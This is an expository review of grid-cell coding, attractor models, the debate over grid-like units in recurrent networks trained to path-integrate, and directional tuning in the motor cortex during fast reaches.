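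| | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 38 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Change for a step of 5 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| Position 43 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The combination (2, 2, 3) repeats only after 60 positions. *Position Estimation Based on Grid Cells and Self-Growing Self-Organizing Map* applies the Chinese remainder theorem to grid modules in this way. By the theorem, the range is the least common multiple of the periods. *From A to Z* notes that the range is greatest when the periods share no factors. Periods of 4 and 6, for example, share a factor of 2, so they repeat together after 12 positions instead of 24.

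If 12 place cells took turns firing, they would distinguish only 12 positions, and a track with 60 positions would need 60 of them. Overlapping fields would help a little, but with on-off cells that have one field each, even the best arrangement distinguishes only about twice as many positions as there are cells. Adding a grid module with period 7 to the other three requires seven more cells and raises their range from 60 to 420 positions. The advantage over place cells is larger in two dimensions, where modules with 3 by 3, 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 phases have 50 cells in total and can distinguish 3,600 positions.

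The periodic code also makes it easy to compute the new position after a movement. For a step of 5, each module adds 5 to its own phase, modulo its period, without information from the other modules. The result is (1, 3, 3), the code for position 43. Some transformers use the same property for modular addition. Dorrell and Whittington contrast this code with cells that have several fields in irregular places. Combinations of such cells could also encode many positions, but the brain would have to learn separately how each combination changes with each step. In a grid module, the active cell and the step determine which cell is active next.

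However, small errors can have large effects. If the module with period 3 slips by one phase at position 38, the combination becomes (0, 2, 3), which is the code for position 18. A similar slip between neighbouring place cells would shift the estimate only to the next field. The brain can correct the error if it uses only part of the range. For instance, an animal that knows it is between 30 and 49 can rule out position 18.

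The Chinese remainder theorem doesn't give the exact capacity of real grid modules, because their phases are noisy and their periods are not whole numbers. In *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008) nevertheless concluded that the grid code is combinatorial, with a range that is vastly greater than the periods of the individual lattices and covers the distances over which rats forage. They suggested that the excess capacity could be used to correct errors. Capacity alone does not show that the brain uses all these combinations, or that hippocampal cells can decode them.

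### The continuous attractor model

Head direction cells, which fire when the head faces a particular way, are the simplest case of a continuous attractor. *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* describes models in which cells with similar preferred directions excite one another more strongly than cells with different ones. If we picture the cells arranged in a ring by preferred direction, their activity settles into a single bump. The bump can rest anywhere on the ring, and activity returns to this shape after a disturbance. When the head turns, additional inputs move the bump around the ring.

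The corresponding shape for a grid module is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. *Locations in the Neocortex* explains that sorting the module's cells by the offsets of their lattices arranges them in a rhombus. A bump of activity moves across the rhombus as the animal walks. When the bump leaves one side, it re-enters on the opposite side, because the animal has moved by a whole lattice step. Joining one pair of opposite sides turns the rhombus into a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus.

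Burak and Fiete (2009), in *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells*, simulated such a network as a sheet of neurons. The activity $s_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau\,\frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j W_{ij}\,s_j + 1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}\Big)$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed of the response, $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, and the 1 stands for a constant excitation. In the last term, $\mathbf{v}$ is the animal's velocity, $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the neuron's preferred direction of movement and $\alpha$ is the strength of the velocity input.

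Each neuron inhibits a ring of neurons around it. If the inhibition is strong enough, uniform activity is unstable and breaks up into blobs, which push one another into a triangular lattice on the sheet. The lattice can rest in any position. Burak and Fiete made it move by shifting each neuron's outgoing connections slightly towards its preferred direction. While the rat stands still, the neurons that push the pattern east balance those that push it west. When the rat runs east, the neurons that push east receive more input, and the pattern slides at a speed proportional to the rat's. A neuron fires each time a blob passes over it, so the places where it fires form a regular grid across the room.

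In a simulation with 128 by 128 neurons, Burak and Fiete connected opposite edges of the sheet and gave the network a real rat's velocity as input. After about 20 minutes and 260 metres, the network's estimate of position was off by less than 15 cm, compared with a grid spacing of about 48 cm. With a plausible range of network sizes and random variation in the spikes, the network integrated velocity accurately for roughly 10 to 100 metres, or 1 to 10 minutes. Rats have been recorded heading straight home without external cues after wandering for 1 to 3 metres, which is well within this range. A sheet with open edges can also work, but only if the input fades gradually towards the edges. Otherwise, distortions at the edges make integration inaccurate across the whole sheet.

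The model accounts for all four facts. Competition between blobs produces hexagons, and all the neurons on one sheet have the same lattice with different offsets. According to *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, different spacings probably require separate networks, because a sheet can convert running speed into pattern movement at only one ratio. Conjunctive cells can move the pattern. In the circuit that Dorrell and Whittington describe, each pure grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, and these project back to pure grid cells whose lattices are shifted slightly in the conjunctive cells' preferred direction. Abraham Vollan and colleagues later used spike timing to estimate connections between layers II and III and found the same shift. This supports the model more strongly than a match with known firing maps would, because the model predicted a connection that nobody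 had measured.

Oscillatory-interference models attribute the grid pattern to a mechanism within single cells. Each cell's own oscillation speeds up or slows down with the animal's velocity, and the cell fires where this oscillation coincides with a rhythm shared by the whole region. Burak and Fiete object that the phase of the real rhythm slips by half a cycle in about a second, during which a running rat covers about a metre. The cell would soon lose track of the animal's position unless external cues corrected it.

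### Recordings from the torus

Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested whether population states in the brain form a torus. They recorded 7,671 neurons in three rats and identified six modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells. They excluded conjunctive cells, whose heading preference adds a further dimension, from most of the analysis.

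For each module, the team reduced the population states to their first six principal components and looked for holes in the cloud of points. The method, persistent cohomology, places a ball around every point and grows all the balls together. As the balls merge, holes open and later close, and the long-lasting ones reflect the cloud's overall shape. A torus is a single connected piece with one enclosed cavity and two independent loops, one around the tube and one around the central hole. All six modules had these features while the rats foraged in an open enclosure, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 versions of the data with shuffled spike times.

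If the cells of a module have identical, evenly shifted lattices, their joint activity must lie on a torus whatever mechanism produces the lattices, so this result alone does not establish an attractor. More informative evidence comes from conditions in which the grid maps break down or the animal has no position to track.

On an elevated track shaped like a wagon wheel, the firing maps of single cells lost their strict periodicity, but the torus persisted and the cells kept nearly the same places on it. A cell's preferred position on the torus moved by an average of 32 degrees between the enclosure and the track, compared with 136 degrees when the team shuffled the cells. The distortion therefore seems to arise in the mapping from the room to the torus, while the relations among the cells stay fixed.

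The torus also appeared during sleep, in five of the six modules during rapid-eye-movement sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. One module lacked it in both stages, perhaps because the recording contained only 72 of its cells. Another lacked it only in slow-wave sleep, but the torus appeared when the team analysed just its 69 cells that fire in bursts. In all the modules, the bursting cells had the clearest tuning to the torus.

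The main alternative to an attractor is a feedforward mechanism, in which grid cells derive their pattern from inputs such as place cells. Place cells can change their relations to one another completely between environments, and the correlations among them also change in sleep, so a torus built from their activity should change too. Gardner and colleagues therefore favour recurrent connections between grid cells as the cause of the torus, though they don't rule out additional feedforward inputs. They also leave open whether the wiring follows a geometric plan or develops through learning.

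*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in the grid cell activity of head-fixed mice running on a wheel in a virtual environment. The movement of activity across the torus was clearly related to the mouse's movement, and changing how far the virtual scene advanced with each turn of the wheel altered the alignment between the torus and the track. *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) uses recordings and a simple model to argue that neural oscillations play a key role in the appearance of the torus. If so, a clear torus may partly reflect how rhythmic the activity is, as well as how the cells are connected.

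### Grid cells and path integration

An attractor could hold the activity on a torus without contributing to path integration, so establishing what grid cells do requires separate evidence. Disrupting the system provides the most direct evidence, and Dorrell and Whittington cite studies in which damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impaired path integration in animals. Such damage also removes head direction cells and cells that fire along borders, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of grid cells.

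Alzheimer's disease provides indirect evidence that grid cells support path integration, since it also affects much else in the brain. Mice with mutations linked to the disease have disrupted grid cells and path-integrate poorly, and people at genetic risk show altered grid-like signals long before other symptoms. In the most precise experiment, Mariana Gil and colleagues in 2018 removed a type of glutamate receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas of mice. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatially tuned cells largely intact, and the mice did worse on a task that required path integration.

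Dorrell and Whittington called this evidence "specific and strong", but the paper's reviewers disagreed in comments *eLife* published with it. One wrote that it is still debated whether grid cells take part in path integration or merely reflect its result. Another considered the 2018 experiment about as good as such work can be, but noted that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the results have other explanations. The same reviewer pointed out that grid patterns become irregular in large environments and in three dimensions, where animals still path-integrate to some extent. Another problem is that many models assume head direction cells supply the direction of movement, but animals do not always move the way they face.

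In their reply, Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the experimental evidence, but they still think path integration is the best explanation. They suggest that the map in the room can be irregular while the torus stays intact, as happened on the wagon-wheel track, and they cite recent work that explains three-dimensional firing as a sequence of two-dimensional maps. For the heading problem, they point to newer results from Vollan's group that suggest two parallel circuits, one tracking the head's true direction and the other an internal direction. They also point to theories in which a system optimised for path integration develops grid cells. Such theories can show that grid cells solve the problem well, but they cannot show that animals use them to solve it.

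## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Burak and Fiete chose the connections of their attractor network so that it would form a lattice. Other researchers train a recurrent network to track position, let training set the connections, and then map where each unit is active. If lattices appear, the demands of path integration may explain why brains have them. Two groups reported such lattices in 2018. Researchers have disputed ever since how much the lattices result from path integration and how much from the designers' other choices.

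### The first results

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network of 100 units on paths of 500 time steps. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and heading and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates as two weighted sums of the units' activity. After training, some units had several firing fields in a regular lattice. In a square arena the lattice was usually rectangular, and in triangular and hexagonal arenas it was closer to the triangular lattice of real grid cells. Other units were active in bands, along one wall, or in irregular places.

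The lattices appeared only when Cueva and Wei both added noise to every unit and penalised the units' squared activity, a stand-in for the energy that neurons use. They also set the speed to zero for much of the time, so the network had to keep its estimate of position stable despite the noise.

Units tuned to the walls appeared early in training and lattices appeared late. Young rats show roughly the same order, with border cells present about two weeks after birth and grid cells maturing at about four weeks. The simulated animal had to turn at the walls, and the network used these changes in movement to correct its errors. Its average error stayed stable on paths at least 10,000 times longer than those in training. In other ways the network resembled the brain only loosely. Its lattices had few periods and no range of spacings, and its connections did not look like those of an attractor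 model.

Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind built a larger network from long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose learned gates control what they store. They trained it to output the activity of simulated head direction cells and of simulated place cells with Gaussian firing fields, rather than coordinates. They added a layer before the outputs and used dropout on it, switching off a random half of its units at each training step. Some units in this layer had roughly hexagonal maps.

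Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, trained a similar network on 256 place cells and 12 head direction cells. It formed hexagonal lattices only when they used a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each update. With faster learning, the lattices became four-sided. When the place cells covered only part of the room, no clear lattice appeared, although the network's error was very low. They also found grid-like maps in a network that had no memory and estimated its position from single camera images. They took this as a sign that grid codes are useful for many tasks. But a network without memory can't path-integrate, so the maps may equally have come from the place-cell targets, which both networks shared.

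Researchers usually measure how hexagonal a unit's activity map is with a grid score. They correlate the map with shifted copies of itself, which for a hexagonal lattice gives a central peak surrounded by six others. They then rotate the resulting autocorrelation map and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal pattern matches itself after rotations of 60 and 120 degrees but not 30, 90 or 150, so the score is high when the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are higher than those at the other three angles.

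Ben Sorscher and colleagues later reported that the hexagonal patterns in Banino's network were indistinguishable from low-pass-filtered noise, a random map smoothed until only coarse structure remains. Smoothing leaves blobs of similar size, and if only a few fit into the arena, some maps will look roughly hexagonal by chance. So in a network with hundreds of units, a few high scores for hexagonal symmetry are weak evidence of grid cells unless smoothed noise scores lower.

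### How the targets select a wavelength

In 2019 Sorscher and colleagues trained a recurrent network of their own and obtained much clearer hexagonal lattices, all with the same spacing and orientation. Activity in this network could not be negative, and its targets were place cells with an inhibitory surround. At distance $r$ from the centre of its field, such a cell has the activity

$$p(r) = \alpha_E\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\,e^{-r^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

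which is a difference of Gaussians. The narrower one, with height $\alpha_E$ and width $\sigma_E$, is the excitatory centre. The other is the surround. In two dimensions, the decomposition of this function contains waves of period $2\pi/k$ in the amount

$$\tilde p(k) \;\propto\; \alpha_E\sigma_E^2\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I^2\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

For a plain Gaussian place cell, the second term is missing and the largest component is the constant one, at $k=0$. If the surround has the same total as the centre, the constant components cancel and one wavelength dominates. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, for example, that wavelength is 78 cm, which corresponds to a hexagonal lattice with a spacing of about 91 cm.

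Sorscher's theory connects this spectrum to learning. It approximates the change of a unit's map $\mathbf{r}$ during training as

$$\frac{d\mathbf{r}}{dt} = -\lambda\,\mathbf{r} + \Sigma\,\mathbf{r}$$

where $\lambda$ reflects a penalty on the weights and $\Sigma$ holds the correlation between the targets at every pair of positions. If the place cells cover the room evenly, this correlation depends only on the distance between the positions. Each plane wave in the map then grows or decays at its own rate, and the waves that are strongest in the targets grow fastest. Their direction makes no difference. In the plane of frequencies, the favoured waves form a ring.

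Requiring activity to be non-negative determines which waves on the ring combine. A unit that cannot go below zero distorts its input, which multiplies waves together, and the product of two waves contains a third whose wave vector is the sum of theirs. If the two vectors are 120 degrees apart, their sum has the same length and lies on the ring, so the targets favour the third wave too. The three waves then reinforce one another and form a hexagonal lattice. If the two vectors are at right angles, their sum is 1.41 times the ring's radius, so the targets do not favour the third wave. An activation function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically does not produce these pairwise products. Cueva and Wei used such a function, which may be one reason their lattices were often square.

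Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues had already obtained hexagonal patterns in 2016 from place cells with inhibitory surrounds, using a version of principal component analysis that allows only non-negative activity. They explained the shape by the constant offset needed to keep a pattern from going below zero. One wave of height 1 needs an offset of 1, two waves at right angles need 2, and the three waves of a hexagonal lattice need only 1.5, because their troughs never all coincide. The standard deviation of the map across the room, divided by the offset, is 0.71 for a single wave, 0.50 for the square lattice and 0.82 for the hexagonal one. The hexagonal pattern therefore varies the most relative to its constant activity. The analysis involved no movement or path integration.

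### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined how often training networks to path-integrate produces grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 m wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, targets and random seed. They counted a network as successful if its estimate of position was off by less than 10 cm. Their criterion for grid cells was lenient, requiring only one unit with a grid score above 0.8.

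Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. These proportions would depend on which settings the search included. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have raised the number of networks with grids. The form of the output had the largest effect on whether grids appeared.

| What the network had to output | Hexagonal lattices |
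|---|---|
| Coordinates | No |
| Place cells with Gaussian fields | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, equal heights | No |
| Difference of Gaussians, other heights | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes, well-chosen widths | Yes |
| Difference of softmaxes, varied widths and several fields per cell | No |

The first row is consistent with Cueva and Wei's results. Their networks needed injected noise and a penalty on activity to form lattices, and neither is among the settings Schaeffer and colleagues list.

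Schaeffer and colleagues discovered the difference of softmaxes when they compared Sorscher's papers with the published code. The papers describe a difference of Gaussians with equal heights. This function is zero at the centre of the place cell's own field and negative around it, and its largest component is the constant one, so by Sorscher's theory it should not produce a lattice. The code instead scaled the centre and the surround so that each summed to 1 across all the place cells, which removes the constant component. Schaeffer and colleagues also searched the range of heights in which the theory does predict lattices. Of the 1,086 networks in that range, one scored better than those with softmax targets, but two others with the same settings and different seeds scored poorly.

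Even the successful networks lacked important features of the brain's grid cells. Nearly all had a single module, and its spacing was not a prediction because it grew with the place field width the programmer chose. Real place cells have fields of different sizes, and often several fields each in large environments. When the training targets had these properties, the networks tracked position just as accurately but the lattices disappeared.

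Schaeffer and colleagues argue that we cannot infer what the brain optimises from a match in tuning between network units and neurons, because different objectives can have the same solution and one objective can have many solutions. They also doubt that anyone would have predicted grid cells from such networks if physiologists had not already found them.

In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues reported that networks with these targets predicted the firing maps of mouse entorhinal cells nearly as well as the maps of other mice did. They measured this with linear regression. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that networks whose maps vary in more independent ways score higher simply because the regression has more distinct patterns to combine. Published scores for five architectures rose with this variety, but Schaeffer and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

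### The reply and the rejoinders

Sorscher and colleagues replied in the same year that grid cells appear in trained networks under the conditions where their theory predicts them. In their view, the many networks without lattices confirm the theory, because most were trained on targets with the wrong spectrum. Schaeffer's group published two rejoinders in 2023. One argued again that the lattice comes from the designers' choices rather than from path integration, and the other challenged the theory's assumptions about place cells.

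Dorrell and Whittington think the theory could still be right even though it needs particular settings, since the brain could use those settings. They consider the place cells a more serious problem. Gaussian fields fit recorded place cells better than differences of Gaussians do, and nobody has found evidence for the link between place cells and grid cells that the theory requires.

One reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's paper objected to using the same model both to find the settings that produce grid cells and to support a claim about what grid cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington answered that a theory always consists of a function and its parameters, and that special settings only narrow what it claims. This defends the theory as a description, but it doesn't make the lattices evidence for path integration, since Dordek's analysis gets hexagons from the same kind of place cell without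 any movement. Sorscher's network has done better on a more recent test. In 2025, Redman and colleagues found that grid cells within a module differ slightly in spacing and orientation, and the network showed loosely similar variation.

Hexagons can also appear with Gaussian place cells if another constraint selects the wavelength. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, required that a small step of a given length move the population state by the same amount in every direction:

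$$\|\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d})-\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{x})\| \approx s\,\|\mathbf{d}\|$$

Here $\mathbf{v}(\mathbf{x})$ is the population state at position $\mathbf{x}$, $\mathbf{d}$ is the step and $s$ is a fixed scale. They enforced the rule by dividing the velocity input by the size of the change it would otherwise cause. Several types of recurrent network then learned hexagonal lattices, though the division into modules was set before training.

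Markus Pettersen and colleagues found that a related rule produces hexagons even without path integration. Their rule requires distances between population states to match distances in the room, but only for positions within a certain range of each other. Dorrell and Whittington point out that this also selects a band of frequencies. Waves much longer than the range barely change within it, so they do not help separate the positions, while very short waves make neighbouring positions too different. The rule avoids implausible place cells, but it has much the same effect as Sorscher's targets.

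### Deriving the code from path integration

Instead of training a network, Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, wrote path integration as a condition on the code itself:

$$\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{d}) = W(\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{for every position } \mathbf{x}$$

The vector $\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})$ lists the activity of all $N$ neurons at position $\mathbf{x}$. The matrix $W(\mathbf{d})$ updates this vector after a step $\mathbf{d}$. The matrix may depend on the step but not on the position, so the same matrix must work for a step of one metre north from any position.

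Two neurons that encode an angle $\theta$ illustrate the consequence. If their activities vary as $\cos n\theta$ and $\sin n\theta$, turning by any amount rotates the pair by $n$ times that amount, and the matrix is an ordinary rotation. Apart from linear mixtures of the two neurons, these are the only varying codes that work. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the population's activity, one for the cosine and one for the sine, so a population of $N$ neurons has room for fewer than $N/2$ frequencies. For position on a floor, every permitted code has the form

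$$\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{a}_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{D}\big[\mathbf{a}_m\sin(\mathbf{k}_m\cdot\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_m\cos(\mathbf{k}_m\cdot\mathbf{x})\big], \qquad D < N/2$$

where $\mathbf{a}_0$ is constant activity and the vectors $\mathbf{a}_m$ and $\mathbf{b}_m$ set how strongly each neuron takes part in wave $m$.

Most codes of this form look like random ripples. To choose among them, Dorrell and colleagues required that activity be non-negative and fixed each neuron's average squared activity. Within these limits they minimised the total confusion between positions,

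$$\mathcal{L} = \iint e^{-\|\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})-\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x}')\|^2/2\sigma^2}\;\chi(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}')\;p(\mathbf{x})\,p(\mathbf{x}')\;d\mathbf{x}\,d\mathbf{x}'$$

The first factor is close to 1 when two positions have nearly the same code and close to 0 when their codes are further apart than about $\sigma$. The factor $\chi$ gives less weight to pairs of positions that are close together in the room, because the animal has less need to tell them apart. The function $p$ gives the probability that the animal visits a position.

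The non-negativity constraint makes single cells periodic. Constant activity uses up part of the limit without distinguishing any positions, so a good code keeps it to a minimum. A lone wave $\cos\theta$ needs a constant offset of 1 to stay non-negative. Adding half of $\cos 2\theta$ raises the lowest point to −0.75, which reduces the offset needed and also sharpens the peaks. Adding further multiples of the same frequency continues this trend, and a set of such frequencies gives a regular lattice of firing fields. The population has few frequencies to share, so many cells use the same ones with different phases. These cells form a grid module, in which the maps are shifted copies of one another.

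The other two factors determine the shape of the lattice. The lower weight on close pairs favours long waves and the limited area the animal visits favours short ones, so the best frequencies again lie in a ring. A hexagonal lattice fits the most frequencies into this ring. Parts of this argument are heuristic, but Dorrell and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the optimum looks as they expected.

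The theory also predicts that neighbouring modules are rotated against each other by a few degrees, typically about 4, because waves that line up leave more positions with similar codes. Modules whose fields are sharper relative to their spacing should contain more cells. In a rectangular room, the best waves fit a whole number of times along each wall. If one wall shrinks to two thirds of its length, most modules should adjust, but a wave that fitted three times still fits exactly twice and can stay unchanged. Dorrell and colleagues report rough agreement with recordings that Stensola's group had published ten years earlier. The theory fails in three dimensions, where it predicts regular lattices but recordings in animals show irregular fields. It also doesn't explain why lattices bend in trapezoidal rooms.

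### Why efficient coding leaves the grids unaligned

Without the condition on $W(\mathbf{d})$, efficiency gives no reason for a code to contain modules. All the cells of a module repeat after the same lattice step, so each responds identically at two positions one step apart. Rotating the lattices of some cells removes the ambiguity. For example, a second cell could have the same spacing but a lattice turned by 30 degrees. If both cells are at a peak, then one step along the first cell's lattice leads to another of its peaks, while the three waves of the second cell add up to −1.2, close to their minimum of −1.5.

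Without path integration, Dordek's analysis and Pettersen's rule for distances both produce hexagonal cells in two groups oriented about 30 degrees apart, which physiologists have not observed. Adding path integration to the same objectives aligns the lattices. Alignment loses some information, but this is outweighed by the benefit of keeping the update after each step simple. Dorrell and Whittington therefore treat alignment as the best sign in the data that the code serves path integration.

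Other accounts also have trouble explaining why neighbouring cells have shifted copies of one lattice. Mok and Love attribute hexagons to a dense packing of concepts or places, and Ginosar and colleagues treat firing fields as particles that repel one another at short range, but neither proposal explains the shifted copies. Stachenfeld and colleagues derived grid-like maps from the statistics of an animal's movements between places. Many of their maps are bands or blobs, and each of their modules has only two cells. R. G. Rebecca and colleagues reversed the usual problem by looking for a code from which the movement between two successive states can be read. They obtained a single hexagonal module, though Dorrell and Whittington disagree with one of their reviewers about how restrictive the assumptions behind this result are.

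### Why several modules need a nonlinear measure

Most of these models produce only one module. Dorrell and Whittington trace this to how the models score the separation between positions. Many of the scores are in effect linear, and keep rising with the distance between population states however large it already is. Suppose one code gives two pairs of positions the distances 0 and 3, and another gives both pairs a distance of 2. The sum of squared distances is 9 for the first code and 8 for the second, so this score ranks the first code higher even though it cannot tell one pair apart. The exponential in $\mathcal{L}$, with $\sigma = 1$, gives a confusion of 1.01 for the first code and 0.27 for the second, so it ranks the second higher. Once two positions are clearly distinct, separating them further barely reduces the confusion.

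Reading out a combination of modules requires a similar nonlinearity. In the earlier example with periods 3, 4 and 5, the summed activity of the three cells active at position 38 is 3 there and still 2 at position 50, which has the same phase in two of the modules. A threshold between 2 and 3 separates the two positions, but a purely linear readout responds to both. Models in which place cells must be a linear readout of the code therefore gain little from having several modules.

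Dorrell and Whittington compared the optimal codes when neurons are scarce:

| Measure of separation | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

When there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are optimal in every case. In a nonlinear code, modules related by simple ratios would repeat together too often, so the optimal code has simple ratios within each module but not between modules.

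Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules arise without being built in. One is Dorrell's own, and the other is a recurrent network that Schaeffer and colleagues published in 2023. That network followed the critics' 2022 proposal that non-negative activity, path integration, a very large coding range and resistance to errors might together produce grid cells more reliably. Both models use Dorrell's nonlinear measure, so they do not confirm the result independently.

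### Band cells do the path integration

The derivation and the 2023 network use a separate matrix for each movement, so they don't show how neurons would carry out the update. In a standard recurrent network, velocity is an input and the weights stay fixed, so researchers can examine the mechanism. Vemund Schøyen and colleagues, and Pettersen's group, found that units with band-like maps seem to do the path integration in such networks. The networks can still track position without their grid cells.

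In 2025 Tianhao Chu and colleagues explained this as the network splitting the two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Two populations of units track movement along different directions, each using a ring attractor like the one for head direction. Each unit responds to distance in only one direction, so its map consists of parallel bands. The objective also rewards hexagonal maps, which the network makes by combining the bands.

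No trained network has so far reproduced the circuit of the continuous attractor model, in which grid cells and conjunctive cells perform the integration. The difference would be hard to see in the overall shape of the population activity, because two independent rings together also form a torus. Experiments that disrupt grid cells are more informative. If the brain worked like these networks, mice without intact grid cells should still path-integrate normally. The 2018 experiment by Gil and colleagues suggests that they do not, though critics have raised reservations about it.

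### The 2026 synthesis and newer networks

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate code for position that permits path integration and respects biological limits, mainly that firing rates must be low and non-negative. They accept much of the critics' case, agreeing that the place cells in Sorscher's model are unrealistic, that most trained networks have one module, and that the mechanism in standard networks does not match the brain's. They also reject the older view that grid cells are simply the most efficient code for space, because irregular cells with several fields do better when movement does not matter.

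They concede to the other side that networks trained with a suitable combination of path integration, position coding and biological constraints reliably develop aligned grid cells. They also value trained networks as a quick way to test hypotheses, provided that theorists then simplify the networks to find out which choices matter. For grid cells, this took about a decade of argument, and the exact set of necessary constraints is still unclear. No optimisation model yet accounts for hexagons, shifted copies, several modules and conjunctive cells together.

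Dorrell and Whittington's synthesis favours a theory they helped to develop, although Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer read drafts. A reviewer suggested that if path integration and efficiency explain one module, the others may exist for a different reason. Dorrell and Whittington replied that their explanation is the simplest available but could be wrong.

Newer networks have mostly improved on the existing recipe. Tang, Barron and Bogacz obtained a single aligned module in 2024 with predictive coding, but they still relied on difference-of-Gaussians targets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, changed how quickly the units respond. In their network of 4,096 units, each new state is a blend of the previous state and the usual update:

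$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{r}_t + \alpha\,\phi\big(W^{\text{rec}}\mathbf{r}_t + W^{\text{in}}\mathbf{v}_t\big)$$

The function $\phi$ sets negative values to zero, $\mathbf{v}_t$ is the velocity, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the units slower. The slower units gave more regular hexagons and more accurate estimates of position than an ordinary network, in which $\alpha$ is 1, and they were more stable when the velocity input was noisy. This suggests that slow units help a network maintain a lattice. However, the 512 target place cells were again differences of softmaxes, so it is unclear whether path integration would have produced a lattice if the place cells had been realistic.

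## Motor cortex during fast, pre-planned reaches

The brain plans ballistic movements in advance and hardly corrects them once they start. They are named after projectiles, which cannot be steered after launch. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the term for monkeys' reaches of about 400 milliseconds and contrast these with movements that last for seconds. Many reaches are ballistic only at the start, and the brain has time to correct them as the hand slows down near the target. The word describes the movement, and physiologists have no class of "ballistic" receptive fields comparable to the Gabor-like fields of the visual cortex.

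Researchers have interpreted motor cortex activity in two main ways. One view, modelled on the visual cortex, is that each neuron encodes a property of the movement, such as its direction. The other is that the motor cortex is a dynamical system, in which the current state of the neural population largely determines its next state and the resulting activity drives the muscles.

### Preferred directions

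The first view owes much to experiments that Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published in 1982. According to *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, a monkey held a handle over a central light and then moved it to whichever of eight surrounding lights came on. About 75% of the cells in the primary motor cortex that were active during the movements were tuned to direction. Each fired most for one preferred direction and progressively less for directions further from it. *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula for this tuning curve:

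$$f(\theta) = b + k\cos(\theta - \theta_{\text{PD}})$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction of the movement, $\theta_{\text{PD}}$ is the cell's preferred direction, $b$ is its average firing rate and $k$ is the increase above the average at the preferred direction. The tuning is broad, and the cell still shows half of this increase for a movement 60 degrees away from its preferred direction.

Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the cells' activity into a population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length that depends on its activity, and the sum of the arrows estimates the direction of the movement. Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the hand moves 30 degrees above rightward. If we measure activity relative to each cell's average, with $k = 1$, the four values are 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. A negative value reverses the arrow, so the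 sum is 1.73 to the right and 1 upward, which points 30 degrees above rightward.

The success of this estimate does not show that the cells encode direction in space. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas* describes an experiment that tested the same cells while a monkey moved its arm and while it pushed against a fixed object. The cells were tuned to direction in both tasks, but the preferred directions in the two tasks matched more closely for some cells than for others.

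### Neurons tuned to movement fragments

Preferred directions also change during a single reach. *Encoding of Movement Fragments in the Motor Cortex* (Hatsopoulos, Xu and Amit, 2007) measured them in 50-millisecond steps and found shifts of 90 degrees or more within 400 milliseconds. The muscles first accelerate the arm and then brake it, and this reversal of force may explain some of the shifts, but not those that occurred before the arm moved.

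Hatsopoulos and colleagues had three macaques chase targets that appeared at random places to find out what the neurons responded to. The task produced a large variety of paths, much as white noise gives a sensory neuron varied stimuli. The team also tested 68 of the neurons in reaches from a central point, and the shifts in preferred direction were very similar in the two tasks (average correlation 0.88).

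The team then modelled each neuron as tuned to a whole fragment of movement. In the simplest version, the probability of a spike is

$$P(\text{spike}) = e^{\,\mathbf{k}\cdot\mathbf{v} + \gamma}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ lists the hand's velocities over a short period, scaled to remove the overall speed, $\mathbf{k}$ is the neuron's preferred sequence of velocities and $\gamma$ sets its general level of activity. The full model also includes the average speed and position of the hand. A period from 100 milliseconds before the spike to 300 milliseconds after it gave the best predictions.

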